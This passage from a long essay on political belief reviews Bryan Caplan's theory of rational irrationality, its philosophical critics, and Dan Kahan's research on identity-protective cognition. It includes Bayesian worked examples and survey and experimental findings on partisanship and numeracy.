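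A person can refuse a bet at ten-to-one odds without changing his mind. He pays $100 if he is wrong and collects $10 if he is right, so he must be about 91% confident to break even. If he is 85% confident, he can expect to lose $6.50 on average. He may also have said "sure" loosely, as people do in conversation. Or he may dislike gambling, or wonder what the listener knows that he doesn't.

Caplan has a better argument that people are sincere, based on his economics students. They deny that high wages cause unemployment but ask for modest salaries when they apply for jobs. A cynic would say that they understood the connection all along, but Caplan asks why they would then get angry with a professor for saying what they already believe. Their anger suggests that they mean what they say in class, although people can also resent a remark they know to be true, as an overweight man might if a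 waiter mentioned his weight.

All these cases show that people act more carefully when they have more to lose, but people whose beliefs never changed would often act the same way. Caplan says that he offers his examples to make his theory seem plausible and that they do not prove it. Only an experiment that pays people for correct answers could show that the beliefs themselves change.

### Mistakes that nobody chooses

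Some critics thought no experiment could help, because the theory contradicts itself. In *Truth Isn’t Self-Evident; Mistake Isn’t Deliberate* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Jeffrey Friedman argued that people cannot believe what they know to be false, so every false belief must be unwitting. He thought people are passionate about their beliefs because they take them to be true. He allowed that someone might distort the facts to avoid an unpleasant truth, but added that they would have no need to if they could simply believe what they knew to be false.

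Friedman's argument refutes the crude version of Caplan's theory, in which people discover the truth and then discard it, but it barely weakens the five-step version. A woman who distorts the facts to avoid something unpleasant ends up sincerely holding a false belief, which is roughly what Caplan says happens with voters.

"Mistake is not a preference," Bennett and Friedman wrote in 2008. "It is involuntary." They argued that Caplan contradicts himself if he means that voters knowingly choose error, and that he is only describing ignorance if he means that they err without knowing it.

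Caplan rejected both halves of the dilemma. He argued that we can say a person holds contradictory beliefs without contradicting ourselves, and that most beliefs are not conscious at any given moment. A soldier may consciously believe that death in a holy war leads to paradise, and unconsciously believe that it leads to being dead. The first belief is harmless in the mosque but might get him killed on the battlefield, so there the second becomes conscious. Caplan also thought that a person could decide to be irrational, much as someone can decide to stop thinking about an ex and succeed.

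Caplan points out that intent lies on a continuum from fully deliberate choice to pure accident. A man who drinks, drives and crashes did not choose to crash, but he chose to drink and drive knowing that this made a crash more likely. Harsher penalties can persuade people like him to drink less or let someone else drive, so the number of crashes responds to incentives even though hardly anyone crashes on purpose. Caplan places many believers in the middle of the continuum, including people who refuse to listen to criticism because it upsets them and people who jump to conclusions on complicated subjects. He accuses them of "intellectual negligence" rather than wilful error.

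The comparison fits some voters better than others. Bennett and Friedman objected that people cannot refuse to weigh an argument they have never heard of. Caplan replied that someone who doesn't know the competing arguments should be agnostic. This is sound advice, but a person is negligent only if they had some warning. The woman who voted for the tariff was warned when a friend told her that most economists disagree with her, and she was annoyed instead of curious. A voter who has never met anyone who doubts tariffs has had no warning, so Friedman's word "ignorant" describes him better.

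Friedman also raised a difficulty about religion that remains even if the steps are tacit. Caplan had said that a person who rejects evolution suffers nothing for it. Friedman answered that this is true only if evolution is true. For a believer who thinks that accepting evolution could lead to eternal damnation, no error could be worse. Yet because religions disagree, most people must have chosen the wrong one despite the enormous stakes they see. Caplan's second step counts only material costs, which excludes hell, but a sincere believer has no reason to exclude it. The lookout is therefore less neutral than it appears, because what a person thinks she stands to lose depends partly on the beliefs she is supposed to be checking.

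Jon Elster and Hélène Landemore made a related charge of incoherence, arguing that people cannot consciously vote or give to improve their self-image, because they feel better about themselves only if they think they are acting for others. They said that people cannot consciously choose irrational beliefs for comfort for the same reason, though they accepted that people deceive themselves about their motives. Caplan replied that his theory needs only self-deception that responds to incentives.

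Lomasky, the philosopher who developed the theory of expressive voting with Brennan, objected to Caplan's use of the word "irrationality" but did not dispute his facts. In Cato Unbound's *Caplan's Republic* (2006), he agreed that voters vent their prejudices but said that this "so-called irrationality makes good sense", because one vote hardly ever changes an outcome and elections are a chance to express attitudes. In *Swing and a myth*, Lomasky (2008) distinguished theoretical rationality, which concerns beliefs, from practical rationality, which concerns actions. Forming good beliefs takes time, and a practical person will not put that above everything else. If she neglects a subject that will never be worth the effort, her choice is sensible, and Lomasky would call the result rational ignorance.

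Rational ignorance explains why someone doesn't study an issue, but not why she is certain about it. Caplan distinguishes people who merely tire of searching for the truth from people who avoid it. One could tell them apart by having a friend offer a two-minute summary of what economists think. Someone who was only saving time should welcome the summary, while someone who was protecting a belief should change the subject.

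### Whether the trade is rational

Caplan makes a descriptive claim and an evaluative claim that are easily confused. He claims that people's beliefs become more biased when bias harms them less, and that people who behave this way are acting rationally, given what they want. Friedman calls the descriptive claim incoherent, because if nobody can believe something for its comfort, people's beliefs cannot respond to how much harm a comforting belief would do them. Lomasky accepts much of the description but disputes how to classify what it describes. Paulson (2023), in *The very idea of rational irrationality*, attacks the evaluative claim and argues that Caplan's explanation of voters fails with it.

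Paulson, a philosopher at Northwestern University, begins with the kind of explanation Caplan offers. Caplan explains why voters hold false beliefs by showing that doing so makes sense, given their preferences and the tiny chance that one vote will decide an election. Paulson calls this a rationalizing explanation and contrasts it with an error theory, which would attribute their beliefs to a mistake. People who do something only because they are confused should stop once they see the confusion, whereas people who are acting rationally should be able to see exactly what they are doing and carry on.

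Voters do not seem able to trade truth for comfort openly. A woman who told herself that she believed in tariffs because the belief was pleasant and harmless would probably start to lose the belief. Caplan can say that this is a quirk of human psychology, and that a perfectly rational mind with the same preferences would make the trade openly. Paulson thinks Caplan has to say this, because Caplan treats accuracy as one more thing people may or may not want. Paulson then tries to show that even a perfectly rational mind could not make the trade.

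He relies on a thought experiment that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) reproduces it. An eccentric billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it, and if you form the intention, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink. By then you will have no reason to drink. You can foresee this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

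Another philosopher, Pamela Hieronymi, gives a starker example. A scientist who can reliably detect intentions offers you $100 to intend to jump out of a third-storey window. Almost everyone senses that something is wrong with planning to form the intention, take the money and stay where you are, even though the plan seems sensible because intending to jump wouldn't injure you.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny's explanation is that people who intend to jump usually do, so the intention is dangerous. If that were the whole explanation, Caplan would have no problem, because a voter's belief that a policy is good almost never causes a government to adopt it. But Paulson thinks Kolodny's answer makes people sound like machines that set themselves going and then wait to see what happens. He prefers Hieronymi's account, in which intending to jump means settling the question of whether to jump. If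 $100 is not a good enough reason to jump, it is not a good enough reason to settle that question in favour of jumping, however unlikely you are to go through with it.

Paulson then replaces the intention with a belief. Suppose the scientist pays you to believe that jumping would be best, all things considered. If you sincerely believed this and made no attempt to jump, you would be acting against your own judgment. The belief therefore commits you to jumping, just as the intention did, and is a bad bargain for the same reason. He thinks political beliefs work the same way. A man who likes to see himself as a rugged individualist may enjoy believing that the government should cut welfare spending, even if the cut would hurt him. To get that enjoyment he must really favour the cut, which commits him to a policy that is bad for him by his own standards. The tiny chance that his vote will bring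 it about doesn't make the commitment wiser.

Paulson thinks it can be rational to believe something against the evidence. He describes a patient who will probably die of a serious disease but is more likely to survive if she believes she will survive. Her belief is practically rational because it helps her and commits her to nothing foolish. The rugged individualist's belief is different because it is about what to do.

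Caplan could reply that his voters never learn that the policy is bad, whereas the woman at the window knows what happens to people who jump. Paulson answers that this describes how people actually think, but Caplan also needs their conduct to be rational. If their conduct is rational, a person who knew all the facts should be able to go through the same steps openly. On Caplan's view of rationality, that person could learn that a policy would be a disaster and still decide separately whether to believe in it.

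Paulson would replace Caplan's theory with an error theory in which false beliefs are an unfortunate by-product of a sensible decision not to study politics. Caplan could then no longer use the word "rational", but much of his description would still hold, because a by-product can respond to incentives, as drunk-driving crashes do.

### Voters who cannot enact anything

Manor (2025), in *Rational irrationality*, defends Caplan by arguing that a voter resembles Paulson's patient more than the woman at the window. His first argument, about feasibility, is that the woman could jump at any moment, so believing that she should jump bears directly on what she does next. If the scientist paid her to believe that she should jump from a window on the moon, the belief would have no such bearing. Manor thinks voters' beliefs are like the moon belief, because no voter can enact a tariff by herself. He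 points out that believing we should build more housing does not commit anyone to building a house.

The argument is weaker than it looks. If the woman really believed that she should jump from a window on the moon, she would be committed to jumping if she were ever beside one. Likewise, a woman who is certain that a tariff is best should be willing to sign it into law if given the power. If she instead wanted to read the trade statistics first, her earlier powerlessness would explain why she had never had to act on her certainty, but it would not show that the certainty was reasonable.

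Manor's example of North Korea is harder for Paulson to answer. An intelligent North Korean has no influence over policy, and he may go to prison or die if he reasons his way to the wrong political opinions. Paulson's argument seems to imply that the North Korean is irrational if he believes what the party wants, which most people would hesitate to say. He might survive by pretending, but if he cannot pretend well enough, he has a powerful reason to believe. Anyone who considers this a good reason accepts that consequences can sometimes justify a belief about policy.

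Manor's second argument concerns the difference that Paulson tried to set aside. Everybody knows what happens to people who jump out of windows, but the effects of policies are hard to work out, and first impressions are often wrong. It seems obvious that keeping out imports saves jobs, and a person needs some economics to see why economists disagree. Manor appeals to Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, in which being rational depends on how well people use limited time, information and mental capacity. By this standard, it makes no sense to ask what an all-knowing mind would believe. A sensible person with limited time will accept what looks true about tariffs and spend her effort on questions where the answer matters to her.

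This is a good defence of the decision not to study, but it makes Caplan's theory look very much like his critics' theories. If the woman favours tariffs because they seem obviously sensible and she has better things to do than check, Lomasky would call her rationally ignorant, and Friedman would say she had made an honest mistake. This explanation leaves out her pleasure in blaming foreigners. Limited time doesn't explain her certainty either, since saying "I don't know" takes no effort. Manor replies that people get the emotional and social benefits of a political belief only if they hold it with conviction, so in politics they may reasonably demand less proof before becoming convinced. But then the woman is certain because certainty is pleasant or useful, and Paulson's objection applies again.

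The voter can admit to herself that she has never studied tariffs because her opinion won't change anything, and still not study them. She would find it harder to stay certain about tariffs after admitting that she is certain because she enjoys it. Manor has therefore shown that her neglect is rational, but not that her confidence is. Caplan's description of voters doesn't require her confidence to be rational, since it could still shrink if she had something to lose by being wrong.

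## Kahan's account: beliefs that protect standing in a group

The woman who votes for a tariff on washing machines might enjoy blaming foreigners even if nobody learned her opinion. Kahan thinks the more important benefit of beliefs like hers is the trust people gain by agreeing with their friends and neighbours.

Kahan took the idea from a theory about why societies fear some dangers and ignore others. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people see the dangers that suit their idea of a good society. Their main example, as Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, was the environment. People who dislike industry as a source of inequality readily believe that factories do harm, since that would be a reason to restrict industry. People who admire competition tend to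 doubt warnings of such harm because they see that the warnings could lead to restrictions. People who respect authority also tend to doubt them, because a warning about pollution implies that those in charge have failed.

Douglas described ways of life along two dimensions. Group is how much people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves, and grid is how far sex, family or rank decides what each person may do. To test the theory, researchers had to place individuals on these dimensions. Wildavsky's student Karl Dake tried to do this with a separate questionnaire for each outlook, but many respondents scored high on two opposite outlooks. The theory doesn't predict which dangers someone will fear if she is both a hierarchist and an egalitarian.

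Kahan and his colleagues replaced Dake's questionnaires with two scales, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. Respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives", and their answers place them at one point on each scale. A short version uses six statements per scale. Its reliability, which measures how consistently people respond to the statements within a scale, is 0.84 for hierarchy and 0.76 for individualism, out of a possible 1.

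Good reliability shows that the statements belong together, but not that they measure membership of a group. None of them is about who a person's friends are or what those friends would do if she disagreed with them. Some, such as the statement that government regulations are almost always a waste of money, are close to opinions about environmental policy, so they unsurprisingly predict views on the environment. The scales also work better for Americans than for people elsewhere.

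Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, treats worldview, party and religion as imperfect proxies for a shared disposition that nobody can observe directly. He therefore sees no point in asking whether ideology or culture is the true cause. This is a sensible approach to measurement, but testing a theory about losing friends also requires evidence about people's friendships, which these scales don't provide.

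### The white male effect

White American men worry less than women and minorities about many hazards, including handguns, pollution, blood transfusions and red meat. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) set out to explain this "white male effect" in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*. Education doesn't account for it, because the differences remain when researchers control for education, and men and women differ even among scientists who specialise in risk. Women's role in looking after others can't explain why African American men judge risks much as women do. Women and African Americans also feel less politically powerful and have less confidence in the authorities, but this explains only part of the difference.

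The team surveyed 1,800 people and found that race and sex affected their fears only in combination with their worldviews. Kahan later explained in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* that white men who are both hierarchical and individualistic, less than a sixth of the population, are so sceptical of environmental and gun risks that they make white men in general appear to differ from everyone else. The difference disappeared once he took this subgroup's scepticism into account.

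Kahan argues that these men earn respect by running businesses and by protecting their families, often with guns, so someone who calls industry or guns dangerous is attacking the roles that give them their status. If so, they should worry more than other people when an activity threatens their status, or when regulation itself is the danger. Kahan reported this pattern in survey data from 2013. It would be hard to explain by boldness or poor information alone.

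Money would be a simpler explanation. A factory owner stands to lose profits as well as respect from environmental rules, and a survey of worldviews doesn't separate the two motives. Nor does it show whether the worldview or the belief about environmental risk came first. Someone who decided long ago that environmental warnings were exaggerated may have become suspicious of government as a result.

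### What an opinion about the climate is worth

In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan (2016) explains why people's reasoning might protect their status at the expense of the truth. He argues that an ordinary person's mistakes about the climate do her no harm, but that taking the wrong side could ruin her relations with people whose help she needs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the barber in South Carolina earns $50,000 a year and would lose a fifth of his customers if he spoke up about global warming. Agreeing with them is worth $10,000 a year to him. Even if a warmer climate will cost him $10,000 over his lifetime, his own opinions and habits could prevent only a tiny fraction of a cent of that loss. He doesn't need to calculate this, because Kahan thinks people adjust their view of the evidence unconsciously, and seeing customers fall silent at the wrong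 remark is enough to prompt the adjustment.

All his customers are in the same position, and so are the people on the other side of the dispute. Kahan calls the combined result the "tragedy of the science communication commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains by grazing one more animal.

### How identity changes the weight of evidence

Kahan locates the bias in how people weigh new evidence and describes it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability. The rule is easiest to state in odds. Someone who gives a claim odds of 3 to 1 thinks it is three times as likely to be true as false, a probability of 75%. Given new evidence, she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged.

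Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating a belief with a likelihood ratio, but it doesn't include a way to arrive at that ratio. A person who wants the truth bases the ratio on the quality of the evidence, while a person engaged in identity-protective cognition bases it on whether accepting the evidence would bring her closer to her group or further from it.

Three hypothetical readers start with odds of 1 to 1 on a disputed claim. Each reads four equally good studies, two for the claim and two against, and each study should shift the odds by a factor of 3. The unbiased reader multiplies her odds by 3 twice and divides them by 3 twice, so she ends at 1 to 1. The other two give full weight to the studies their group would like and ignore the rest.

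| Reader | Two studies for | Two studies against | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | × 3 × 3 | ÷ 3 ÷ 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Group accepts the claim | × 3 × 3 | × 1 × 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Group rejects the claim | × 1 × 1 | ÷ 3 ÷ 3 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

Few people ignore unwelcome evidence altogether, but milder bias works the same way. If the reader whose group accepts the claim counted each opposing study as 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, he would end with odds of 9 to 4 in favor of the claim, or a probability of about 69%.

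More evidence widens the gap between the two readers who ignore unwelcome studies. After ten studies on each side, their odds are 59,049 to 1 and 1 to 59,049, while the unbiased reader is still at 1 to 1. Evidence that clearly favours one side doesn't help much either. With three studies for the claim and one against, the unbiased reader reaches 9 to 1, but the reader whose group rejects the claim counts only the study against it and ends at 1 to 3. This is why Kahan expects opposing groups to keep disagreeing however much valid evidence they receive, unless something changes what they stand to lose by accepting it.

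In a 2011 experiment, Kahan and two colleagues looked for such reweighting. They showed a large sample of Americans the photographs and CVs of scientists, all members of the National Academy of Sciences with posts at prestigious universities. Half the participants read that a scientist considered global warming, nuclear waste or concealed handguns a high risk, and the other half read that he considered it a low one. Participants then said whether he was an expert on the subject. Kahan reports that their answers depended heavily on whether the scientist's position was the usual one among people who shared their outlook. The CV was the same in both cases, so participants were not judging it on its merits alone.

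### The same pattern without loyalty

Confirmation bias could also produce those answers. A person with this bias gives evidence more weight when it fits what she already believes, whatever her group thinks. Suppose a reader who has no interest in groups starts at odds of 1 to 1, and the first study she reads supports the claim, which moves her to 3 to 1. If she then dismisses whatever contradicts her, she ends at 9 to 1, while a reader who does the same after first reading an opposing study ends at 1 to 9. Newspapers that print different studies first could therefore divide two groups of readers exactly as group loyalty would.

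Readers who begin with slightly different beliefs drift apart in the same way. If they started at odds of 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, they would finish at 18 to 1 and 1 to 18. In Kahan's model, identity shapes both a person's earlier beliefs and the weight she gives to new evidence, so her earlier beliefs only appear to cause the bias. Someone who sees only the final opinions can't tell whether identity or earlier beliefs caused it.

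Two groups' beliefs can move further apart even when nobody is biased. Kahan imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study showing that humans are warming the planet, and who all agree that the study triples the odds that this is true. A Democrat who thought the claim 33% likely moves to 60%, but a Republican who began at 1% only reaches 3%. The other two Republicans don't move, because they had read the study before and already taken it into account. The Democrats' average rises from 64% to 81%, and the Republicans' from about 26% to just over 26%. The gap between the parties grows by almost 17 points, although all six people reasoned correctly.

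This is a problem for the experiment with the scientists' CVs. Someone who is confident that humans are not warming the planet has some reason to doubt a meteorologist who thinks they are, just as most patients would doubt a doctor who recommended smoking. Kahan himself points out that judging a source by one's existing beliefs is consistent with Bayes' theorem. Doing so may even be sensible when checking the source some other way would take more effort than the answer is worth.

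Kahan recommends experiments that give everyone the same evidence and vary whether it suits their group. In another of these, participants watched a film of a protest. Some believed the protesters were opponents of abortion outside a clinic, and others believed they were supporters of gay rights outside a military recruitment centre. People with opposite worldviews disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked pedestrians or screamed at them, and their opinions depended on which protest they thought it was. Although participants could not have had prior beliefs about this particular crowd, they may well have used beliefs about how such protesters usually behave to interpret a confusing scene.

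A better test changes what a belief would mean for a person's group without changing what she already believes about the facts. Kahan and colleagues came close to this in 2015 by telling some participants about geoengineering, technology that might counteract warming without strict limits on emissions. People who favoured free markets then found the evidence for global warming much stronger. People who distrusted markets found it less convincing than they did after reading a call for tighter emissions standards. News about a remedy has no bearing on whether the planet is warming, so confirmation bias gives no reason to expect either change.

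The result is good evidence that people's wishes affect how they weigh evidence, but weaker evidence that the wish is for standing in a group. A man who dislikes regulation might resist the evidence even with nobody around to judge him, because it points towards rules he would hate, and resist it less once he hears of a remedy he finds acceptable. That pattern would fit Caplan's theory as well as Kahan's.

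In another type of experiment, researchers gave some people information about nanotechnology, a subject few had any opinion about. Those who read it divided along political lines more than those who did not. James Druckman and Toby Bolsen got similar results independently of Kahan's team. But people who know nothing about nanotechnology may still have a general view of new technologies and the companies that sell them, and reason from that.

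To isolate the effect of group standing, an experimenter could invent a question, record what each participant believes about it, and then tell some of them that their party has taken a side. She could also tell half the participants that fellow party members will see their answers. If concern for standing drives the bias, the bias should grow when the party has a position and participants expect fellow members to see their answers. Kahan accepts that scholars still dispute whether motivated reasoning is the best explanation of political disagreement about facts, and experiments have not yet settled the dispute.

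### Do groups punish dissent?

The barber's $10,000 was invented, but Kahan's argument depends on penalties that are real, or at least expected. Lawson, Anand and Kakkar (2023), in *Tribalism and tribulations*, looked for such penalties on Twitter. They followed 51,537 pairs of users over two periods, without the users' knowledge. Users who did not join the rest of their group in sharing fake news had less interaction with other members later.

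These users were interacting with people they had chosen, which makes the result more convincing than answers about an imaginary case. But getting fewer replies on Twitter is a much lighter punishment than losing a job. Two users who stop sharing the same stories may also have grown apart for other reasons, such as a new interest or new friends.

*Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* (Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments that provide more direct evidence. American partisans preferred party members who sought out information favourable to their own side, and penalised those who were receptive to opposing views, especially when their openness suggested dissent.

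Spelman and colleagues then tested whether people accurately predict how much they would be punished. In one study they recruited 500 Democrats and Republicans who held their party's usual view on abortion, immigration or guns. Half predicted how a fellow party member would react if they switched to the other party's view. The other half said how they would react to a party member who had switched. Across ten studies with 4,535 participants, people expected more rejection than others said they would show, by an average of 0.87 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. Kellogg Insight's *Bucking the Party Line May Not Be as Perilous as People Think* reports that members of both parties made this mistake.

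People who had actually changed their minds overestimated the social backlash, as did those who only imagined doing so. PsyPost's *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* describes an exercise that shifted the beliefs of 147 participants, who expected harsher reactions than they got. Two months later, the researchers contacted 93 of them again and reminded about half of how their views had changed. Only those who were reminded still expected too much punishment.

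Dissent can still hurt the dissenter. Partisans could treat dissenters quite badly and still treat them better than the dissenters feared. Most participants were also judging strangers or people they barely knew, who had little to lose by their disapproval. The barber has more to lose, because his customers know him, talk to each other and can get their hair cut elsewhere.

Kahan's explanation of belief depends more on the penalty a person expects for disagreeing with her group than on the one she would suffer. A Democrat who wrongly thinks her friends would drop her over gun control has as much reason to agree with them as one who is right. Exaggerated fears of rejection therefore help explain why people conform, although they count against the idea that people are calculating well.

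Groups do not reward every kind of loyalty, however. *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* describes experiments in which participants judged people who had chosen whether to punish someone. Participants thought better of those who punished, but worse of those who did so without first looking at the evidence. This held even when the researchers gave participants, all Democrats, a reason to doubt the person's loyalty. So refusing to read the opposing case may not earn much respect. The safest course is to read it and find it weak, which is what someone does by giving unwelcome studies a likelihood ratio of 1.

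### Why not just pretend?

If friends punish people for what they say, a dissenter could keep her friends by voicing the group's view while privately holding her own, accurate one. The most serious gap in Kahan's argument is that it doesn't explain why people come to believe the group's false claims rather than just repeat them.

Spelman and colleagues surveyed 131 partisans who had moved away from their party's view on some issue during the past year. Those who expected more rejection from other party members were more likely to have begun censoring themselves on that issue, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of about 0.2). Any fear of rejection had not prevented them from changing their minds.

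People can also adjust political signals deliberately. In *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, researchers asked 480 left-wing or right-wing participants to choose tweets for an audience of ten. Participants received a bonus for each audience member who liked most of their choices. Some tweets stated a political allegiance openly, while others hinted at it in ways that mainly the participants' own side would notice. Participants adapted their choices to the audience's politics, which they could do without changing their beliefs.

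The philosophers Eric Funkhouser and Daniel Williams have each tried to explain why belief might still be worth having. Funkhouser argues that most beliefs help people navigate the world, but some also signal to others which side a person is on, and may do so even if they are false. Williams calls beliefs socially adaptive when people form them, without realising it, because of how others are likely to respond. He expects such beliefs where others reward them and being wrong does the believer little harm.

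Their accounts help answer the objection because sincere belief is a more consistent signal than pretense. Someone who pretends has to remember what she is supposed to think, show anger when it is expected and avoid slips. If her friends find her out, they may consider her a liar as well as a dissenter. A sincere believer doesn't face these risks. Kahan makes the related point that beliefs about guns or the climate reliably dispose people to act in ways that show whose side they are on.

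Pretending also has to be worth the effort. The barber never uses his opinion about the climate, so privately holding an accurate one does him almost no good. If hiding it takes any effort, he does better without it. The farm adviser in his town uses her opinion at work, so she does better to keep the accurate belief and watch what she says.

This suggests that people will mostly hold their group's beliefs sincerely when they see its members every day and have no practical use for the truth. They will pretend to hold them more often among strangers, or when they need the truth for their work. The evidence doesn't yet settle whether they do. PsyPost's *People share fake news because they don't want to be ostracized* (2023) notes that Lawson and colleagues left open whether social penalties make people believe false stories or only make them share them.

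### Comfort or standing

Caplan's voter can enjoy a false belief alone, but in Kahan's account the benefit depends on how other people respond to the belief. The two theories therefore make different predictions when a belief is comforting but no group cares about it, or when a group insists on a belief that comforts nobody.

Democrats and Republicans must have shared many of the errors in Caplan's 1996 survey, because the public differed from economists by more than very liberal Democrats differed from very conservative Republicans. A Democrat does not prove her loyalty by exaggerating the harm that imports do if her Republican neighbour exaggerates it too. Kahan's theory is about questions that divide groups, so it explains little about an error common to both. Caplan's theory can explain such errors, but so can plain ignorance.

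Caplan's account has more trouble explaining why opinions come in sets. As Kahan points out, evidence about the climate has no bearing on whether concealed handguns reduce crime, yet Americans who agree on one of these questions tend to agree on the other. Comfort alone doesn't explain why someone who enjoys one belief should also enjoy the other. The pattern is much easier to understand if both beliefs signal membership in the same group. Caplan could reply that people enjoy agreeing with their friends, which is surely true, but then his explanation depends mostly on the group.

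Frightening beliefs also fit Kahan's account more easily than Caplan's. A person who thinks that industry is destroying the planet gets little comfort from the belief, but she may gain the trust of friends who share it. Caplan would have to argue that she enjoys her indignation, or enjoys seeing a danger that others miss. Some people do, but a theory that counts even frightening beliefs as pleasant is difficult to test.

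Observing people who change social groups would help distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the tariff voter moves from a town that depends on an appliance factory to a port where most people live by trade. Her belief should weaken as she makes new friends if she held it to stay in good standing with her neighbours. If she simply likes the belief, it should survive the move until being wrong harms her. Living in the port might also teach her more about trade, so a researcher would have to compare her with people who had received the same information but kept their old friends.

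Caplan thinks the two theories support each other. In his post on Bet On It, he regretted that Kahan had not cited *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, which in his view makes many of the same points. But he welcomed more research on "the shameless religiosity of the political mind". He also agreed with Kahan that unpaid answers are a better guide than paid ones to how people think as citizens.

Kahan and Caplan still disagree over whether reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group is "too rational", mostly because they apply different standards. Kahan also relies on experiments in which skilled reasoners were the most biased. He takes this to mean that they were using their skill to protect their standing. Caplan conceded only that "a little rationality is a dangerous thing".

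Spelman and colleagues' results raise a doubt even by Kahan's standard. A person who overestimates how harshly her friends would treat her gives up accuracy to avoid a partly imaginary penalty, which is not obviously in her interest. The barber loses nothing by this, because being right about the climate would not benefit him and even a small real penalty is reason enough to agree with his customers. But if the farm adviser's clients would forgive her for mentioning global warming, and she says nothing because she is sure they wouldn't, some of them will plant the wrong crops and blame her for the harvest.

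## Whether better reasoners are more biased

People gain the same trust by agreeing with their group whether or not they are good at arithmetic. But if they reason partly to keep their standing in the group, skilled reasoners should be better at defending its beliefs. They are more likely to find the flaw in a study that contradicts those beliefs and to follow a difficult argument in one that supports them. Kahan therefore predicts that the most skilled members of opposing groups will disagree most.

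A more familiar explanation, which Kahan calls the science comprehension thesis, is that people disagree about the climate or nuclear waste because they know little science and trust their gut reactions. This leads to the opposite prediction, that people who know more science and think harder should agree more with scientists, and so with each other.

Skill might also make no difference to the gap between groups. Group loyalty could bias good and bad reasoners equally. In that case, ignorance would not explain the dispute, and good reasoners would not be using their skill to serve their group.

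*Is Epistocracy Irrational?* (Gibbons 2022) recounts that, before Kahan, the political scientists Milton Lodge and Charles Taber found that people who did well on a test of political knowledge were more likely to seek out arguments for their own side and spent more effort attacking arguments against it. However, Gibbons notes that people often learn about politics because they already care about a cause, so the partisanship may come before the knowledge. Kahan's tests largely avoid this problem because they cover arithmetic and general science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and few people learn these things out of loyalty to a party.

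### Science literacy and the climate

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). Participants also answered questions on basic physics and biology and attempted 14 mathematical word problems. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and participants had to find the price of the ball. Most people first think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Problems like this measure numeracy, which includes both the ability to calculate and the habit of checking an answer that feels right.

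People with higher scores for science literacy and numeracy worried very slightly less about the climate (correlations of −0.05 and −0.09). If ignorance explained why people don't worry, they should have worried more. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average, and hierarchical individualists rated it at 3.15. As combined scores for science and numeracy rose, concern rose a little among the egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell a little among the hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between these two cultural groups was therefore widest among the people with the highest scores, and the same was true of their opinions on nuclear power.

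These correlations are tiny. If ratings varied as much within each group as in the whole sample, a person who scored better than about five sixths of her group would differ from the group's average rating by only 0.3 or 0.4 points, while the groups were more than four points apart. The study gives good reason to doubt that skill closes the gap, but only weak evidence that skill widens it.

A survey also can't show why the gap widens. Druckman and McGrath (2018) suggest that Democrats and Republicans may disagree about the climate because they have different ideas of which information is credible, not because they reject information they dislike. For example, two engineers who both want the truth might trust different experts and read them carefully. Each would take in more than a neighbour who only skims the headlines, so the engineers would end up further apart than their neighbours. Kahan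 and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and said that it needed experimental tests.

Other researchers have since found the same widening gap in the US population. But when they studied how people interpreted climate evidence and revised their beliefs over several rounds, they found little support for the idea that science literacy causes biased reasoning. In the General Social Survey, more knowledgeable Americans are more likely to hold the view typical of their party or religion on stem cell research and human evolution. This is not true of genetically modified food, which is controversial for other reasons. Identity protection predicts this difference, but so does the credibility explanation, because parties and churches tell their members what to think about evolution more often than about genetically modified food.

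Kahan (2013) added an experiment in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*. He gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems, such as the bat-and-ball problem, that each have a tempting wrong answer. Conservatives did no better or worse than liberals, contrary to the theory that conservatives are less reflective. The participants who scored highest were the most likely to credit or dismiss evidence according to their politics. The evidence was complicated enough that a casual reader might not have noticed which side it favoured. Reflective participants may therefore have looked more biased partly because they understood which side the evidence supported. If so, careless partisans would have been just as biased once somebody explained it to them.

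### The skin cream and the gun ban

A problem with a definite right answer makes bias easier to recognise. For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults such a problem in spring 2013. Some read that researchers had compared patients who used a new cream for a skin rash with patients who didn't. These participants saw the four counts below, without the percentages, and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who didn't.

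| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Because 298 people used the cream and only 128 did not, the right comparison is between the proportions who improved. About 75% of users improved (223 of 298), compared with about 84% of non-users (107 of 128), so on these figures the cream appears to do harm. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two easy shortcuts would give the wrong answer. One is to look only at users and see that 223 improved and 75 got worse. The other is to compare the 223 users who improved with the 107 non-users who improved. Both suggest that the cream works.

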